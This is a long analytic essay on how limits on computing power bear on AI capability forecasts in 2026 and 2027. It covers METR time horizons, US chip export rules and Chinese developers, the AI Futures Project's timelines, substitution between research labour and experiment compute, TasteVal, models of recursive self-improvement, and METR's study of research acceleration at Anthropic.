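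Forecasters who extended the trend did fairly well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls guessing that the best measured time horizon, then about five hours, would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The guess looked too low within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. But it was close to METR's November figure of 27 hours, which came from different tasks.

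### Has compute slowed yet?

Compute growth has not yet slowed at the leading American developers. By Patel's figures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power was growing about 3.3-fold during 2026, the same as OpenAI's long-run rate. The world's stock of chips was growing more slowly than before, but those two companies were taking a larger share of it. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe begins around 2028, so their forecast of the delay can't be tested yet.

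The proportional rule fit the data poorly when tested, though. Time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or grew tenfold a year, which under the rule would have required tenfold growth in compute. They grew almost twice as fast as the rule predicts.

*METR Time Horizons* offers one explanation for the fast trend. Developers scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and the pace should drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Suppose it takes 5% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.3-fold. Its share then triples each year and reaches 100% in under three years, after which it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, the fast trend is temporary. The trend had not slowed by November, which is some evidence against the explanation, but 2027 will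 be a better test.

The other explanation is that AI is now doing enough research that progress depends less on compute. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at the company to AI's contribution to research and rules out extra compute as the cause. If METR is right, a compute slowdown would slow progress less than the proportional rule implies.

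On the faster trend, AI would also reach some milestones before compute slows. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year. The last column halves the growth rate from January 2028 onward.

| Task length, 50% success | 3.6-month doubling throughout | Growth halves in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | September 2027 | None |
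| One year | October 2028 | June 2029 | 9 months |
| Ten years | September 2029 | June 2031 | 21 months |

### Chinese developers as a test case

Some Chinese developers may soon lose compute. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 H100s. Earlier rules restricted shipments of chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips abroad.

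Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, one major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it would expect the gap between releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it lost all overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. One of the sources said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall.

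If a new model takes a fixed amount of compute, a doubled wait implies that Moonshot expects to keep about half of its compute. Under the proportional rule, losing half of its R&D compute would set Moonshot back by one doubling, or about seven months at 3.3-fold annual growth, which is close to the delay expected for K4. If the remaining compute then grew at the old rate, Moonshot would stay about seven months behind its old path, and later releases could return to six-month intervals. A gap between releases that stayed at 12 months would mean compute growth had slowed.

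Chinese developers are also losing the chance to distil OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute of its own. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and both it and OpenAI now work to block such campaigns. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance.

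Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but missed that date partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule can explain little of this delay, since it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing providers 90 days to get licences. One of Reuters' sources expects the rule to delay the release further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

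The effects of losing compute and losing training data are harder to separate at Moonshot, because the safeguards had already slowed it before the rule. To replace compute, it has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. To replace training data, it has begun distilling models from Google and Meta. The losses also multiply, so a developer that kept half its compute and needed twice as much for the same result would take four times as long.

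All of this rests on unnamed sources and forecasts. The 90 days end in mid-February 2027, so the rule's full effect on release dates can't be visible before then. If K4 is delayed to mid-2027 even though Moonshot finds other models to distil, lost compute will be the more likely cause.

### How the AI Futures Model turns compute into dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also based on effective compute, but in its model AI contributes to research. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, starts with projections of a leading company's compute and human staff. In each simulated year, people and AI coders write the code for experiments, and experiment compute limits how many they can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. These lessons improve software efficiency, which the model multiplies by training compute to get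 effective compute. Higher effective compute improves the AI's coding and research taste, and both improvements carry into the next round of research.

To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters plot time horizons against effective compute and extend the curve to the horizon they think full automation of coding needs. In the simulation, the company hits the milestone when its effective compute reaches that point. The Superhuman AI Researcher follows once the AI's research taste is good enough. The model estimates only very roughly what level of research ability corresponds to TED-AI and ASI. The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values to get a probability for each date.

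Older forecasts instead based the compute threshold on the human brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec used this method to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 median was 2050, and Davidson's later model gave 2040. Both assumed that algorithms would improve by only 30% a year, according to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at that rate, compared with about two at the actual rate.

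Limits on compute moved the AI Futures Project's dates by less than other changes did. Its December 2025 model put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and counting experiment compute as an input accounted for another. The remaining three came from changed parameter estimates and a smaller expected speed-up from partly automated research. The Japanese trade journalist 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the later dates to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, but these explain at most two of the five years.

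The shape of the time-horizon curve affects the forecast more than either compute change does. The forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, used a plain exponential, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030.

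### How the dates moved in a year

The table shows the central estimates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. From August onwards, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI or ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 | Kokotajlo 2031 | ASI in July 2034 (the model's central value) |
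| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount | | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027, all forecasters | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

These changes had little to do with chips. In April, AI Futures Project cited the longer time horizons of new models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

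The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a way to forecast the Automated Coder's arrival from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, instead of from time horizons. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that this gain doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. On those assumptions, the Automated Coder arrives after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. His overall forecast was six months earlier, partly because the full model allows for AI speeding up its own improvement. The August forecasts were still very uncertain, with Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder running from June 2027 to October 2070.

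The change in November followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure gave February 2027, and a straight-line projection of research taste gave July or September 2027. The trend in employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

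The most direct November estimate for ASI is a simple model by Davidson, in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if it can keep improving without more compute. In December 2025, Lifland had put a 30% chance on ASI arriving within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance on it arriving within three years. So if the November forecasts are right about 2027, a central date of 2034 for ASI looks much too late.

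The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if developers had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The gap between these two views matters for compute because the expected slowdown in chip supply would start too late to delay a 2027 milestone, while one that slips past 2028 would fall in the years when compute may be growing at half its old rate.

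### Shorter horizons inside companies

The main objection to the early dates is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used data from AI companies' own research and found an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

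OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a rough 50% time horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The 80% result extrapolates far beyond the tasks used to fit the curves, but it agrees with Naam's figure.

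Agents inside OpenAI have become much better at succeeding half the time but hardly any better at succeeding reliably. Some of the weakness may come from the tasks, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

METR's 50% time horizon of 27 hours is 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 15 minutes. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of the time. This could explain nearly all of the gap at 50%, but would leave a three- or fourfold gap at 80%. OpenAI's staff may also use stronger models than the public ones METR tested, which would make the true gap wider.

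Shorter time horizons on real work don't necessarily delay the Automated Coder, because the forecasters defined its required horizon on METR's scale and chose a long one partly to allow for messier real work. The November forecasts also depend mostly on how fast research is moving, which Naam's figures don't measure. His objection matters most for forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. For those, a 33-fold error is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace. If compute growth halved during that time, they would take three years.

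## How this differs from compute's role in recursive self-improvement

The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces their successors. Chips limit that research differently from how they limit deployment. Once a model exists, the number of copies a developer can run is proportional to the number of chips it has. With a quarter of the chips, it can run a quarter as many copies. Research depends on both compute and labour from people and AI agents. More or better labour can make up for some missing compute, but forecasters disagree about how much.

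### What a cut in compute does to each

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the pace of AI progress as

pace = φ × X^ε

X is the compute a developer spends on research, and φ is the productivity of that research, which rises as models get better at helping with it. The exponent ε is the compute elasticity, meaning that 1% more research compute raises the pace by about ε%. Gan, an economist, assumes ε is one half rather than estimating it. At that value, four times the research compute doubles the pace, and a quarter of it halves the pace. Cutting deployment compute to a quarter reduces the number of deployed copies to a quarter, whatever ε is.

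| Compute elasticity ε | Pace of research on a quarter of the compute | Deployed copies on a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who thought the programme might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. That guess matches the value of 0.7, since log 5 / log 10 is about 0.7.

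The two effects also arrive at different times. On the day of the cut, customers lose three quarters of their copies, but the developer's best model is as good as before. A year later, at ε = 0.5, the developer has made six months' progress instead of twelve. The pace may then recover, as in the Moonshot example, if compute grows at its old rate again.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

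Researchers choose an experiment and write its code, chips run it, and the result guides the next choice. To see how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, suppose that the two inputs matter equally today, so that 1% more of either raises research output by half a percent. Economists then write

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where L is labour and E is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E, the form economists call Cobb–Douglas. The table holds experiment compute fixed and adds labour.

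| σ | Output with 2× the labour | With 10× | With 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 266× |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers could not more than double the speed of research on the same chips, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or more. The three rows differ by less than 10% when labour doubles, so it would be hard to tell from a company's records which row it is in until AI had multiplied its labour many times. Past data are even less informative because the leading developers added staff and chips together.

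### The case that experiments cap the acceleration

Inference Magazine argued around the start of 2025 that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. AIs doing research would also need chips, which a company would have to take from those experiments. The magazine concluded that a company should not run AI researchers if their ideas were no better than those of the best people.

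That conclusion depends on how many chips each AI researcher needs. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. If it used them all for experiments and had 10,000 researchers, it would have 87 chips per researcher. The 10,000 figure is generous, since it is roughly the whole staff of a leading developer. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, moving some chips from experiments to running AI researchers speeds up the work as long as an AI researcher as good as a person needs fewer than 87 chips.

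If each AI researcher needs ten chips and σ = 1, the best plan puts 385,000 chips on AI researchers. The company then has 4.85 times as much labour and 56% of its old experiment compute, so research goes √(4.85 × 0.56), or about 1.6, times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the best plan moves only about 146,000 chips, and research goes 1.24 times as fast. The argument for running no AI researchers is therefore wrong at ten chips per researcher, but the argument that experiments keep the gain small still holds if σ is low.

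The cap would be tighter if researchers had to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones. A developer whose compute and model size both grew 3.3-fold a year could run no more of these tests each year than the year before, and extra researchers would add little.

### The case that better ideas get round the cap

The formula counts the compute spent on experiments, but progress depends on what researchers learn from them. If an AI chooses experiments twice as well, the effect is the same as doubling the chips, which raises even the ceiling at σ = 0.5. Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early, or skip an experiment whose result they can predict. As methods improve, running a model of a given ability takes less compute, so the same chips support more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) judges that the bottlenecks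 "don't clearly seem strong enough" to stop AI from improving very quickly once it has automated all of AI research.

Anthropic tested part of this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

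*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It includes eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, which kept coding skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 H100-hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding model and compute limit. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

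Each model's score is its compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a result divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 H100-hours where the expert needed 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If all of a company's experiments became 2.3 times as efficient, the gain would equal about eight months of compute growth at 3.3-fold a year.

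Several features of the tests make that gain uncertain at a real developer:

- The tasks need one chip and give quick, clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.
- The final scores, as opposed to the compute needed to reach them, have improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Research runs usually gain less and less from each extra hour, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute.
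- Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AIs' official submissions by novelty. It found tuning, combinations and modifications of known methods, but no invention.
- The human experts chose experiments for a problem that somebody else had set. The tests leave out the choice of which problems are worth solving.

TasteVal also tests how well thinking can replace experiments. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, but its total cost rose 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

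### Estimates of whether AI progress can sustain itself

Each software improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a fast loop alone does not produce a software-only acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition for acceleration as a sum of two effects. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements directly, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. If 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by more than 1% through the two effects combined, the growth rate rises with no extra chips or staff. For example, if the direct effect is 0.4%, progress slows down when the indirect effect is 0.4% (0.8% in total) and speeds up when it is 0.7% (1.1% in total).

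Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The uplift that AI engineers reported implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly four times needed. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger.

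Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a less certain answer a month later. In his model, AI has to do more kinds of research task and also use fewer chips for each. If only the range of tasks grows, the fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly, and if only efficiency improves, essential tasks that still need people slow down the rest. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both the range of tasks and efficiency to double more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli's central estimates were 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A software-only acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations.

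The two studies differ partly because Cunningham and colleagues relied on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which was changing quickly, while Tadepalli relied on past growth in efficiency and in METR's time horizons. The rate of efficiency progress is the least certain input to Tadepalli's simulations, since published estimates of it differ about tenfold. When he sorted the simulations by that rate, an acceleration occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

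Tadepalli's 49% also leaves out experiments. His model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, and he says the model cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent an acceleration. If experiments are hard to replace, 49% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, but their 9% would not reflect a bottleneck that appears only when AI labour becomes far more plentiful.

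Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the equations of Cunningham and colleagues. Better experiment choices make the loop self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values, provided AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself for only half of those values, and for none once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. In the AI Futures Project's model, the same doubling rate raises from 51% to 88% the chance that better research taste alone produces an accelerating loop. Jaffe and Sherburn call both exercises naive extrapolations.

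### METR's study of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

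METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues used that guess to arrive at their 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that Anthropic's jump with Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not last. METR rules out that cause for the acceleration it measured.

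Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The result does fit an earlier company estimate. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

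Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the labour required. Training compute also contributes to progress and didn't speed up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. In the earlier model of time horizons, compute supplied 1.7 of OpenAI's 3.3 doublings a year and algorithms the other 1.6. Doubling the total to 6.6 while compute stays at 1.7 requires 4.9 doublings from algorithms, three times as many as before. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ = 1, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Cotra adds a little because ideas have become harder to find, and arrives at about tenfold.

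According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a similar number. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging their own productivity, so the two numbers may be similar by chance.

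Earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.6-fold in engineering and about 1.15-fold in AI progress overall. The same arithmetic gives a similar overall figure of 1.13-fold, since the square root of 1.6 is 1.26 and algorithms are assumed to supply half of all progress. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

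METR's result also bears on σ. Even the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone would need algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast, but with equal inputs and σ = 0.5, extra labour could at most double their pace. So either σ was higher than 0.5, or Anthropic also ran more experiments or chose them better. Both are probably true, because the computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI was growing about 3.3-fold a year. The study therefore shows that AI labour can add a great deal while compute is growing quickly, but it is weaker evidence about a software-only acceleration, where compute stays fixed.

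METR saw no significant bottleneck, in experiment compute or anything else, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this view, which changed several times as it received more data.

### OpenAI's compute and the work done with it

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent's running time) for each human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median had been $14 in late March, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026).

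These are measures of input. People had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and OpenAI does not expect research to speed up as fast as the agents' hours increase. The closest measure of output is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot, so it is unclear from the record which mattered more. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

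The inference bill gives an estimate of how much of a developer's hardware its researchers' agents use. If half of the $600 daily bill is gross profit and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the median researcher's agents occupy about six H100s around the clock, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile occupy about 73. OpenAI had roughly 87 R&D chips per employee at the end of 2025, and more per researcher. Most researchers' agents therefore still used a small share of the chips, but the median bill had grown about 40-fold in five months, and another 40-fold increase would require more chips than the company had for R&D.

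### Where the two limits meet

Customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips. In Gan's model, a developer going at full speed puts 45% of its compute into serving customers, 50% into capability research and 5% into safety. If it moves a tenth of its total compute from capability research to customers, research compute falls by a fifth. At ε = 0.5, the pace of progress then falls by 11%, while the company can serve 22% more copies. In the short run, the shift increases service by a larger percentage than it slows progress.

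Research compute is divided between running experiments and running the AI researchers that design them. In TasteVal, the experiments used 40 H100-hours, which cost $100 of the average $282 total at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Most of the other $182 went on tokens. If half of that $182 is profit, the rest would pay for about 36 H100-hours, nearly as many as the experiments used. The AI researchers' share could fall quickly, since better use of the cache cut the cost of the model that designed the experiments about fivefold in an early trial.

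When one use runs short of chips, a company often moves chips within research before it moves them to customers. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the research workloads OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra fell by 59% in a week, and 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute and that governments collect the figures confidentially. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a developer short of chips is slowing its research or turning customers away.

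Faster research also increases the number of copies a fixed number of chips can run. If algorithmic progress went twice as fast, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. A developer that could run 1% of the copies people wanted, and whose compute grew 3.4-fold a year, would then meet that demand in about 1.3 years instead of 2.0.

A lasting shortage reduces deployment by more than the share of compute lost, because it also slows this improvement. Suppose a developer loses three quarters of all its compute, and its stock of chips then grows at the same rate as before. At first, it can run 25% as many copies as it otherwise could. If the loss halves the pace of research, the compute needed per copy falls 1.7-fold in the first year instead of threefold, so the developer can run only 14% as many copies after one year and 8% after two.

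Serving customers also helps fund research. By Patel's figures, Anthropic's compute can earn several times its rent, and that income pays for more chips. A developer that turned away all its customers to speed up research could run more experiments this year but would have less money for hardware next year. Inference Magazine guessed in early 2025 that companies use about 60% of their compute for customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, the share for users is about a third, which suggests that a company can give research much more than Inference Magazine guessed and still grow.

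### Counting one limit twice

A forecast based on observed progress already reflects the compute shortage under which that progress was made. Anthropic doubled its pace with the chips it had. A forecaster who extends that trend and then halves it because experiments are a bottleneck counts the same bottleneck twice, unless there is reason to expect the bottleneck to tighten, such as the slower growth in chips after 2027.

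Some milestones also include a compute limit. For example, the 2025 definition of the Automated Coder caps the AIs at 5% of the company's compute, so adding a delay for the company to get enough compute to run the coders would count the same limit twice.

A forecaster can also count the same compute shortage twice, once in the date of the first AGI and again in the wait for enough copies. Suppose that slower compute growth delays the first AGI from the end of 2029 to the end of 2032, and that the world's stock of chips nearly triples in those three years on the slower supply path. The forecaster makes this error by calculating the wait from the 2029 stock and adding it to the 2032 date. If the compute needed for a copy falls threefold a year and the stock grows 1.4-fold a year, the calculated wait is about nine months too long.

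Evidence about one limit is also weak evidence about the other. Anthropic rationed Claude for much of 2026 because it was short of chips for customers, yet its models were improving twice as fast as before. Conversely, METR's finding of no research bottleneck for a year doesn't mean that Anthropic will be able to offer its next model widely.

The same mistake appears in arguments that rely on large numbers of AI copies. A developer might be able to run AI labour equivalent to a thousand times its human research staff. With experiment compute fixed, that would speed up research twofold if σ is 0.5 and 266-fold if σ is 2, and σ can't be inferred from the number of copies.
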